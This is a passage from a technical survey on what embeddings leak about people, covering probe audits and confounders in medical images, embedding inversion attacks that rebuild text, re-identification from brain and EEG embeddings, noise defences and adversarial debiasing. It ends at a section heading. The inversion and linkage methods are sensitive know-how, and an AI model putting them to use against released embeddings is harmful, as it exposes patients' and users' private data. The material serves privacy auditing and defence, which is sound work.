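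In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on the embeddings of 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected photographs that the probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe to recognise those. Although the object was absent from these photographs, the second probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for an object also used similar directions in the embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Much of the normal horse probe's accuracy presumably comes from recognising the places where people photograph horses.

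### How much of "race" is race

In medical images, this matters most for race, because race has no agreed physical definition and is correlated with many things that do show up in a scan. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested the effect by deliberately changing the correlations. They trained whole networks on heart ultrasound videos rather than probes on frozen embeddings, but the same problem can arise in both.

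With one standard view of the heart from a Los Angeles hospital, Duffy and colleagues' network distinguished White patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.59, which fell to 0.57 when they balanced the number of men and women in each group. They then skewed the data by sex or age, for instance so that 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. Depending on the skew, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the extreme it approached the score of a network trained to predict sex or age directly, so the "race" network was evidently predicting sex or age instead. Skewing race had little effect on the scores for sex and age. Predicting race from the patients' other illnesses, without any images, gave an AUROC of 0.62, about as good as the networks trained at that hospital.

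How staff take the picture can have a similar effect. A 2024 study by Lotter, cited in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), found that technical settings, such as whether the view is from the front or the side, contribute a good deal to the recognition of race in chest radiographs. Sutariya and Petersen therefore used only frontal views, kept one image per patient, and randomly flipped and rotated the images while training a network to detect disease. A race probe on the frozen network had an AUROC of 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, well below most of the survey results. The difference can't all be credited to these precautions, because the encoder was different, the test set had been balanced by race and disease, and the study ran no comparison without them. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the CheXpert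 score further, to 0.59, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but made no difference on MIMIC-CXR.

Other evidence suggests that such confounders leave much of the result for X-rays unexplained. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that body mass index (BMI) alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, while their image networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients in the same BMI range. As Rahbar notes, the other confounders they measured didn't account for the result either, and the networks could still predict race from heavily degraded images. The ultrasound and X-ray findings may both be right, since the images are very different, but no study can rule out confounders it didn't measure.

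A confounded score still counts as a leak for the custodian. But the score depends on how age and illness are distributed in the test data, which may be one reason scores differ between hospitals.

### When a probe misses the information

Linear probes can miss information in a single number, as well as information that depends on two numbers together, as in the earlier example with the product. Suppose an embedding is one number $x$, and patients fall into two equally common groups. In group A, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. In group B it follows $N(0,9)$, so the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 3 instead of 1. Logistic regression gives $x$ a weight of zero because the two means are equal. Using $x$ itself as the score gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because a random patient from group B is as likely to have a lower value than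 a random patient from group A as a higher one.

Large values in either direction nevertheless point to group B. The best rule switches where the two distributions are equally high:

$$e^{-x^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,e^{-x^2/18} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}\ln 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |x| \approx 1.57$$

Guessing "B" whenever the absolute value is above 1.57 is right for 88% of group A and 60% of group B, or 74% overall. Using the absolute value as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

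An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that every cut is useless, even on the score it was computed from. The one-sided rule "above 1.57 means B" is a plain cut on $x$, and it is right about 62% of the time, since it catches 30% of group B and wrongly flags only 6% of group A. AUROC averages over all cuts, and here the good ones and the bad ones cancel out.

What an embedding reveals therefore depends on who is looking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise with V-information, or usable information. The $\mathcal V$ is a stated class of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the sensitive attribute $S$. If a predictor gave the true value a probability $p$, its penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits. $H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid E)$ is the lowest average penalty that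 the class can reach, or approach, when it sees the embedding, and $H_{\mathcal V}(S)$ is the lowest when it doesn't. Usable information is the improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(E \to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S) - H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid E)$$

In the example, guessing 50% for everyone gives an average penalty of 1 bit. Logistic regression on $x$ can't improve on that, so the information it can use is 0 bits. A predictor that can check whether $|x|$ is above 1.57 can assign group B a probability of 84% above the cut and group A a probability of 69% below it. This lowers the average penalty to about 0.80 bits, so at least 0.20 bits are usable.

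Ordinary information doesn't depend on the observer in this way, and by a well-known theorem, processing data can't add information about anything else. Usable information, by contrast, can increase through processing. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a realistic reader can't use it until somebody decrypts it. In the two-group example, squaring $x$ is enough to let logistic regression find the best rule. Recipients are free to process the embeddings, so a custodian who assumes that they will use only linear classifiers has chosen too narrow a class $\mathcal V$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what the embedding adds to something the observer already knows, such as the diagnosis.

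Usable information has a workable bound on its estimation error, unlike ordinary information in high dimensions. If no predictor in the class ever assigns a probability below 1%, Xu and colleagues' theorem bounds the error with 10,000 patients at about 0.36 bits, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class, at 95% confidence. This worst-case bound is larger than the 0.20 bits in the example. With a million patients, the 0.36 bits would fall to about 0.04.

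### What a probe report has to state

A probe's score applies to a stated class of predictors, so a report needs to name the probes, their sizes, the settings the auditor tried and the number of labelled patients used for training. It also needs to say where the labels came from and how the auditor split the patients. In a small dataset, one split isn't enough. On a single split, Rahbar found that a pretrained encoder beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 on sex, age or diagnosis in five of 30 comparisons. After averaging over 50 splits, only one such comparison was left, and the largest single-split advantage, 0.241 against 0.084, fell to 0.023.

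A probe's score also needs a baseline. In the EEG audit, Tai trained the same decoders on random numbers and on embeddings shuffled between recordings, then subtracted the best of these control scores from the real one. The difference was reliably above zero in all eight settings, for people absent from the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has trained on test questions, adds a stricter comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the groups. For a radiograph, that classifier might use only age, sex, view and diagnosis. If it predicts race as well as the probe does, the auditor has no evidence that the embedding reveals more about race than those four facts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing probes on data that differs from the training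 data, which for a hospital could mean data from patients elsewhere.

A negative result needs equally specific wording. A report could say that, with 5,000 labelled patients, neither a linear probe nor an MLP with 64 hidden units had an AUROC above 0.53 on new patients from the same hospital, rather than stating that the embeddings contain no information about race. It could also give the interval around each score.

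## Attacks that recover text, identity and signals from embeddings

The audits described so far all started with a labelled attribute. An attacker who recovers the original text from an embedding, or works out whose scan it came from, doesn't need labels and may learn things the custodian never thought to check for.

### Rebuilding a text by guessing and correcting

Early attacks on text, such as Song and Raghunathan's, recovered many of a sentence's words but not their order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. The attacker has the embedding of a hidden text and can send other texts to the same encoder. One language model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second language model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording.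 The attacker repeats the embedding and correction steps until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of a word), according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026). Elaasar and Lopes adapted the attack to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and compared them with GTR-base, an older open encoder. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million web passages and tested it on five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

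| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were user instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not clinical notes. Many probably followed a few common patterns, which would make them easier to reconstruct. When a language model reworded the general instructions while keeping their meaning, exact recovery fell with all three encoders. The attack may therefore rely partly on how people usually phrase things, although the rewording could also have made the texts harder to recover in other ways.

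Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack with a wrong embedding or with none, so their results don't show how much of its success came from the language model's guesses. This matters less for exact matches than for partial ones, because an attacker is very unlikely to guess a 60-character sentence by luck unless it is common. They also trained each attack only once and allowed at most five rounds of correction, so a better attack could raise the figures or change the ranking of the encoders.

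A password gives a language model far fewer clues than a sentence does. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of vec2text, tested the attack on 1,000 passwords at each of three difficulty levels. One version of the attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

### Attacks with little or no paired data

Vec2text needs a new attack model for every encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) report in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* that the original version used 5 million passages with their embeddings and took two days to train on four graphics processors. Their method, ZSinvert, needs no paired data from the target encoder, though the attacker must still be able to query it. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to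 the target embedding. A separate model then combines several rough reconstructions into a better one. They trained that model on 400 passages and the embeddings of a single encoder, but it also improved the results for three others. Inverting a passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

They counted success with the F1 score, which measures how many words two texts share, regardless of order. Suppose the original has ten words, the reconstruction has eight, and they share five. Then 5/8 of the reconstruction is right and it covers 5/10 of the original, so

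$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.625 \times 0.5}{0.625 + 0.5} \approx 0.56$$

On 32-token passages, ZSinvert scored between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also attacked emails from the energy company Enron, and GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the original. This test is a low bar, since one correct name or topic is enough, but it is closer to what an attacker cares about than perfect wording. For example, the reconstruction of a message congratulating someone on a promotion was badly garbled but still included the promotion and the new job title.

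In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) assume instead that the attacker has a small number of leaked texts with their embeddings. The attacker first trains a decoder for their own encoder, using 150,000 public sentences. They then use the leaked pairs only to fit a linear map from the target's embeddings to their own. A linear map is enough because different encoders evidently arrange texts in similar ways.

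With 1,000 pairs, the attack scored between 0.38 and 0.46 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap that counts only words in the same order. It scored 0.41 on two of OpenAI's encoders. Vec2text reached at most 0.17 with the same pairs. The decoder's best possible score was 0.54, on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, so the translation between encoders lost fairly little. Chen and colleagues describe an attack with a single leaked pair as partly successful, but it scored about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for random embeddings.

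The attacks surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) all require either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs, so custodians might try to stop them by keeping the encoder private. But a hospital that uses a public encoder gives attackers that access from the start, and hiding the encoder's name may not help much. The paper studies search systems that use embeddings to find documents in a public collection, and shows that an attacker can work out which of several candidate encoders a system uses from only the sets of documents it returns.

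### Adding noise to the embeddings

A common defence is to add a small random amount of noise to every number in an embedding before releasing it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, tested this on GTR-base embeddings, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They measured text recovery with BLEU, which scores matching short sequences of words from 0 to 1. Vec2text scored 0.63 on clean embeddings and 0.13 on noisy ones. Retraining it on noisy embeddings raised the score only to 0.19, so a custodian who stopped testing there could reasonably have concluded that the noise worked.

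Most of the failure comes from the correction step. GTR-base produces 768 numbers, so the noise moves an embedding by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. If the attacker can query only the noisy encoder, the embedding of each guess is noisy too, and the difference between guess and target contains about √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39 of noise. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise stays the same size, so the second language model increasingly corrects the text to fit the noise.

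Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network to remove some of the noise from both embeddings before comparing them. The network never saw a clean embedding, but the attacker did need to know how much noise to expect, which can be estimated to within about 1% from ten queries with the same text. The BLEU score rose to 0.49, and it was still 0.40 when the noise was twice as strong as in training. The encoder and the defence had not changed, so a failed attack does not prove that an embedding is safe from a better one.

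Results for a single method can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.54 for ZSinvert on GTR embeddings with noise of 0.01, while Wang and colleagues report 0.15. The two groups used partly different texts. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker query the encoder without noise, which Wang and colleagues did not allow, so both figures may be correct for the attacker each group assumed.

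Stronger noise does hinder inversion. At a noise level of 0.1, ZSinvert's F1 fell to between 0.30 and 0.38, but the embeddings were already useless for finding relevant documents. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes concentrating the noise on the dimensions that reveal a chosen kind of information, to preserve the others. This again requires specifying in advance what to hide.

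Chen and colleagues' results suggest that one of the several defences they tested works, although they concluded that none does. This defence adds noise designed for local differential privacy, which limits how much the released embedding can depend on the exact text. They counted it as a failure because the attack kept more than 25% of its original score. But for one encoder, the attack scored 0.43 on unprotected embeddings and 0.12 on random ones, so an attacker with no information would also have kept 29%. On the protected embeddings, the attack scored between 0.11 and 0.13 across all the encoders in that test, which is no better than random.

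The noise therefore stopped this attack, but it is less clear whether it would stop others. This attack did not adjust for the noise. Chen and colleagues also report that, at the weakest privacy setting, the protected embeddings were almost as good as the originals for classifying sentences, so they must still carry some information about the text.

### Matching brain scans to people

Linking two records is easier than reconstructing either of them. Bajar and colleagues treated each brain scan in turn as the released one and searched the rest of the dataset for the scan with the most similar embedding. They counted a success when that scan came from the same person.

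In the first dataset, with 150 people and follow-up scans over several years, the success rate ranged from 14% to 92% across the five encoders, compared with 0.7% for guessing. In the second, with 69 people, it ranged from 90% to 99.7%, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Every scan in these tests had at least one true match. A real attacker would also encounter patients who aren't in their own collection, and would have to tell them apart from genuine matches.

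The second dataset is weaker evidence. It has up to 12 scans per person over at most nine visits, so some matches may be between scans from the same visit. Bajar and colleagues mention a related dispute about earlier work on eye scans and chest radiographs, in which Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argued that near-identical images explained the apparent re-identification. That explanation is less plausible for matches between scans taken years apart. Fifteen anatomical measurements, used without a learned embedding, also matched 75% of scans in the first dataset and 99.9% in the second. The identifying information is in the shape of the brain, so an encoder that preserves anatomy also preserves that information.

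On the first dataset, scans were hardest to match using embeddings from SAM-Med3D, an encoder trained to outline organs. Only 14% could be matched, compared with 92% for AnatCL, which was trained on brain anatomy and age. But a classifier could infer a patient's sex from SAM-Med3D's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 68% for AnatCL and 50% for guessing. A hospital that chose SAM-Med3D over AnatCL to prevent linkage would therefore disclose more about its patients' sex.

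### Four tests on the same EEG embeddings

Tai designed an audit to make such comparisons. It covers four kinds of leak (copies of the signal, membership, identity and attributes) in three EEG encoders, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. The main dataset has recordings from 20 people, and Tai repeated parts of the audit with LaBraM on three other datasets of up to 23 people.

The check for copies, which was the least demanding, found no neighbouring stretches of raw signal that were almost identical. Such copies could have made decoding trivially easy. Tai did not try to rebuild the raw signal from the embeddings, so this result is hardly evidence that an attacker couldn't.

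A membership attack exploits a classifier's tendency to fit its training records better than new ones. In the version Tai used, the attacker trains several copies of a classifier, some with a given record and some without it, and measures each copy's error on that record. The attacker then checks which group the real classifier's error resembles more. Across eight combinations of encoder and data, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.70. These figures are for the small classifier that a recipient trains on the embeddings. Tai did not retrain the encoders, which would have been necessary to test whether someone's recordings were in the encoders' own training data.

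To identify a person, the attacker uses earlier recordings of every candidate and assigns a new embedding to the person whose average embedding is closest. This method chose the right person 95% of the time with BIOT, 76% with LaBraM and 47% with EEGPT, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 people. On a sleep dataset with 13 people, LaBraM's rate was only 20%. The attack cannot identify someone who is missing from the attacker's recordings, so Tai reports no identity results for the tests that split the data by person.

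The attribute test did use separate people for training and testing, with 13 and seven respectively in each of five random splits. The correlation between the decoded and true frequency patterns exceeded that of the random and shuffled controls by 0.40 for BIOT, 0.28 for LaBraM and 0.39 for EEGPT. As a practical example, Tai also used LaBraM's embeddings to predict which of five sleep stages new people were in. Balanced accuracy was 51%, against about 20% for the controls.

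### Carrying an attack from one encoder to another

Tai's decoders also worked across encoders. The attacker trains a decoder on embeddings from one encoder, such as BIOT. They then run the same training recordings through another, such as LaBraM, and fit a linear map from LaBraM's embeddings to BIOT's. Together, the map and the original decoder recover the frequency pattern from new people's LaBraM embeddings. This resembles Chen and colleagues' attack on text, which also requires some data that has been run through both encoders.

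The transfer succeeded in all six directions between the three encoders. Average gains over the controls ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, and the lowest bound of the six 95% confidence intervals was 0.081. The encoders differ in design and training data, so using an unusual encoder is unlikely to be a defence by itself. Tai also proves that such a transfer must work if two encoders expose enough of the same information in a suitable form, but does not measure how much information the encoders share.

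Tai also proposes a joint release rule, which would have blocked the embeddings in all eight settings. The rule subtracts the larger of the membership and identity results from the attribute gain and blocks the release if the difference is positive. It is crude because a correlation and an excess in AUROC are not on the same scale, and Tai accepts that the difference doesn't measure harm. The separate results are enough to show that embeddings can pass the membership test and still reveal attributes.

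Noise also reduced some leaks more than others. In a test where the same people appeared in training and test data, strong noise reduced the identification rate for BIOT from 92% to 26%. The attribute gain fell from 0.84 to 0.35 but remained far above the controls. In a simpler task of telling sleep from waking in new people, the same amount of noise lowered an attacker's balanced accuracy from 91% to 80%, or to 82% if the attacker allowed for the noise.

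The audit also tested a defence that trains the recipient's classifier with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise during training. Tai reports that this left the attribute leak almost unchanged unless it also ruined the classifier. The test design made that outcome inevitable, because the attribute to hide and the task to preserve were both the person's sleep state. Differential privacy here protects the records used to train the classifier but doesn't alter the embeddings, so an attacker who has the embeddings can train another classifier without it.

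Tai states that the audit did not reconstruct raw EEG signals, identify people missing from the reference collection or infer medical diagnoses. The groups were too small to establish how often the attacks would succeed in the wider population. The audit shows only that the defences Tai tried failed, and proofs that cover every attacker in a stated class need different methods.

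## Adversarial debiasing and what fresh attackers still recover

A custodian who can train the encoder can use adversarial debiasing instead of adding noise to finished embeddings. This method is meant to keep a sensitive attribute out of the embeddings by training the encoder against a probe.

### Training an encoder against a probe

The method uses three networks: the encoder, a task classifier that predicts the label $Y$ from the embedding, and an adversary that predicts the sensitive attribute $S$ from it. The classifier and the adversary each train to lower a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. The encoder's weights change to lower a combination of both losses:

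$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

The minus sign means the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does worse. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary's performance counts relative to performance on the task.

The gradient-reversal layer lets all three networks train together. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to make data from two sources hard to tell apart. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes embeddings through unchanged. Training then works backwards through the networks to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each weight would change the loss. On the way back, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$, so the same calculation trains the adversary to reduce its loss and the encoder to increase it.

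Suppose a small increase in one encoder weight would lower the task loss by 2 units and the adversary's loss by 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the encoder's loss would change by −2 + 5 = 3, so training reduces the weight, which makes $S$ harder to predict but worsens task performance. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the change would be −2 + 1 = −1, so training increases the weight even though this makes $S$ easier to predict.

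### What it promised to unknown users

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by a situation much like the hospital's. A data owner sells embeddings to firms whose plans it doesn't know. Some firms care only about accuracy, and others may want to discriminate. If the embeddings could guarantee fair predictions in both cases, the owner wouldn't need to restrict the firms or rely on their goodwill.

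In their theorem, an adversary's score is the sum of the fractions of the two groups that it identifies correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. If a firm's classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, an adversary could assign everyone approved to the first group and everyone rejected to the second. It would be right for 60% of the first group and 55% of the second, for a score of 0.15, which equals the gap in approval rates. The best possible adversary must do at least as well. So if the best possible adversary scores 0.05, no classifier trained on the embeddings can have a gap above 0.05, whatever its task.

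Training does not guarantee the best possible adversary. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a weak adversary would lead the owner to underestimate the unfairness. The population matters too. According to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), nobody can guarantee fairness without access to the distribution of the data at the time of use.

One test of adversarial debiasing used health records and insurance claims from over 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the sensitive attribute. The debiased embeddings gave smaller gaps in error rates between the age groups than four alternatives on seven of ten prediction tasks that the encoder had not trained for. A separate MLP could still identify a patient's age group from the embeddings 76.1% of the time, against 78.7% without any fairness training and about 74% for always choosing the larger group. The adversary may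 still have worked as designed, because the reported version penalised only what the embedding revealed about age among patients with the same health label. Health itself presumably differs with age, so an embedding that encodes health could still reveal age.

### The tweets that still revealed race

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading the adversary's own score can be. They trained an encoder to classify tweets as positive or negative, using emojis as the labels and deleting them from the text. The attribute to hide was the author's race, Black or White, which earlier researchers had inferred from dialect and location. The race labels are closely tied to wording, so Elazar and Goldberg describe this as an extreme case. They balanced the 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets by sentiment and race, so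 guessing either one is right 50% of the time.

Elazar and Goldberg found that a classifier could predict race with 64.5% accuracy from embeddings trained without an adversary. When they added an adversary, its accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, so the debiasing appeared to have worked completely. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

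An attacker with 56% accuracy on single tweets can often do better by combining several from the same person. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on one author's tweets are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower.

They also trained encoders to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives a new attacker's accuracy in all four experiments, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

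| Task | Hidden attribute | No adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The mention results have weaker support than the sentiment result, which Elazar and Goldberg checked on new tweets. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, found that the mention attackers did poorly on new samples. Attackers trained on embeddings from the encoder without an adversary also did poorly, so the original scores seem to reflect peculiarities of one sample. The gender and age data came from only 436 people, and the attackers may have partly learned to recognise those people.

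### Why the adversary's score is poor evidence

The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture and trained on the same tweets, but the adversary had to learn from an encoder that kept changing. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the first is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The adversary learns to use the first number. The encoder's next updates move the information to the second number, which the adversary still ignores. The adversary's accuracy drops to 50%, although a new linear probe would be right every time. The adversary would eventually learn to use the second number, but the encoder could then move the information again. Real updates are more gradual, but the encoder still only has to fool this adversary with its current weights.

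Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, express the problem in terms of information:

$$I(E;S) = I_{\text{adv}}(E;S) + D$$

The left side is all the information the embedding contains about the attribute. $I_{\text{adv}}$ is the part the adversary captures, and $D$, which is never negative, measures how far the adversary's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. In the example with two numbers and equally common groups, an adversary that assigns everyone a probability of 50% captures 0 bits. The embedding still contains 1 bit, so $D$ is 1 bit. Training the encoder lowers $I_{\text{adv}}$, which is only a lower bound on the leak, and does not limit $D$.

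Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can rely on features of an attribute correlated with the one it is meant to detect. An adversary is also a probe, so it can do the same, and the encoder may then suppress those features instead of the intended ones.

To check whether the encoder had merely memorised how to hide race in its training tweets, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was between 58% and 64% across the four experiments, so the attributes were recoverable even from tweets the encoder had been trained on. Rare words may be part of the explanation, because training offers few chances to adjust how the encoder handles them. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed.

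The adversary's score therefore can't serve as the audit. An auditor needs to freeze the encoder, discard the adversary and train new attackers on the embeddings, preferably testing them on people who were in neither the encoder's nor the attackers' training data. This was not standard practice in 2018. Elazar and Goldberg point to a paper from that year on private text representations that reported only the adversary's accuracy.

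### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix the problem by making the adversary wider, increasing $\lambda$, or using several adversaries with different random starting weights. The original adversary had a hidden layer of 300 units. Widening it to between 500 and 8,000 units didn't help with sentiment and race, where new attackers scored between 56.2% and 58.1%. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units worked best, at 54.3%, while 5,000 units gave 60.2%, slightly worse than having no adversary.

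Raising $\lambda$ reduced the leak of gender and age at some settings, but it never reduced the leak of race in the sentiment experiment, where a $\lambda$ of 5 stopped the encoder from learning sentiment. Training against five adversaries at once worked better, and fresh attackers then predicted race with 54.8% accuracy, gender with 54.1% and age with 55.7%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the main task.

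Elazar and Goldberg then made the two races unequally common among positive and negative tweets, as they might be in real data. New attackers, trained and tested on balanced tweets, scored 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five. A custodian could not have predicted from the settings which would work.

Adversarial debiasing does reduce leakage. In the balanced sentiment experiment, a single adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 64.7%. The custodian can also tune the method, provided the tuning is based on new attackers' scores. With 10,000 test tweets, however, sampling error alone is about one percentage point in either direction, almost as large as the difference between one adversary and five. The lowest of many scores is therefore partly luck, and the chosen encoder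 needs a final test on data that played no part in the choice.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

The gap between the training adversary and a new attacker persists. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured it for six adversarial methods applied to motion-sensor recordings. The methods aimed to hide a person's gender and identity while preserving the activity, such as walking. They alter the recordings instead of an embedding, but they train against an adversary in the same way. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100 is the accuracy on unprotected data, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18 for gender, while new attackers scored between 56 and 66. For identity, the adversaries scored between 0 and 7 and new attackers between 31 and 50. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which gave them a reason to make these six look bad, but the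 gap was large in every case.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger test of eight methods on six datasets, mostly of financial, census and criminal records. For each method, they trained encoders at 11 strengths of protection, from none to the maximum. They then used automated machine learning, which searches through many classifier types and settings, to predict the sensitive attribute on held-out records. In all, they trained about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 automated searches.

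When debiasing was strong, the attacks did little better than guessing against methods that add randomness or round the embedding to a few possible values. Against gradient reversal and three other methods that do neither, they did much better than guessing at many or all debiasing strengths. On criminal records, the gradient-reversal model's decisions were mostly fair between ethnic groups at high strengths, but its embeddings still revealed ethnicity, so a custodian can't take fair decisions as a sign that the attribute is gone. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that such decisions can look fair simply because the final classifier is weak.

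Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the leaks. It states that every layer preserves all the information about $S$ if the network has no randomness and its nonlinear function never gives two inputs the same output. This is too strong as stated, because the weights can discard information before the nonlinear function acts. For example, a layer that uses only the first of its two inputs loses any attribute recorded only in the second. They also accept that information that survives may be in a form no realistic attacker could use. The experiments are better evidence, because gradient reversal leaked in much the same way with a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

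Giving the adversary extra training doesn't guarantee that the encoder will hide sensitive attributes either. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex, tissue and the dataset of origin. They updated the adversary five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Logistic regression still recovered considerable information about these attributes, though usually less as the adversary's weight increased. One reason they give is that an attribute may be correlated with age, in which case removing it completely would conflict with predicting age.

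*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports a more thorough audit. It protects image embeddings by training against a network that tries to reconstruct the image. Its developers then trained new attackers on the protected embeddings, varying the attackers' size, learning rate and training length, and found only marginal gains beyond their chosen settings. They conclude that the attacker was near its theoretical capacity, but the search supports only the narrower claim that more tuning wouldn't have helped this kind of attacker much. The noise defence on text embeddings also looked effective, even against a retrained vec2text, until Wang and colleagues changed the attack's design. Against *FairNVT* (2026), a related defence that combines noise with a fairness penalty, deeper attackers recovered more of the sensitive attribute, although still much less than without the defence.

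### Users who cannot retrain the encoder

Adversarial debiasing needs access to the encoder's training, which most users of a released encoder don't have. Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, a public encoder trained to predict emojis from 1.2 billion tweets. An attacker could infer race from its embeddings with 84.7% accuracy, but few users could retrain it at that scale with an adversary. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) note in *BLIND* that labels for the sensitive attribute can also be costly to collect.

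A user can instead train a small network on top of the frozen encoder. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) trains a single linear layer to hide technical traces that image files leave in embeddings. The researchers created labels by saving images with different JPEG compression settings, then alternated between training a linear classifier to predict the settings and training the layer to make that classifier fail. This made the settings harder to predict for various encoders and also reduced sensitivity to other technical traces that the layer had not been trained on.

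Adversarial debiasing also needs to be tested with new attackers, as do trained erasers such as AdS and FaRM. An invertible linear layer removes nothing, because a new linear probe can build the inverse into its own weights. To stop such a probe, the layer has to map some directions of the embedding to zero, or shrink them so much that the probe doesn't learn to use them in training.

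## Linear erasure and what its proof guarantees

Linear erasure multiplies every finished embedding by a fixed matrix that maps one or more directions to zero, so it needs no access to the encoder's training. Researchers first found those directions by repeatedly training classifiers. Since 2023 they have been able to compute the directions from averages, with a proof that no linear predictor can then predict the sensitive attribute better than a constant guess.

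To compare the methods, suppose an embedding has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two equally common groups of patients have mean embeddings (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Over all patients, $x_1$ has variance 2, $x_2$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The group means differ only in $x_1$, but $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$.

### Deleting one classifier's direction at a time

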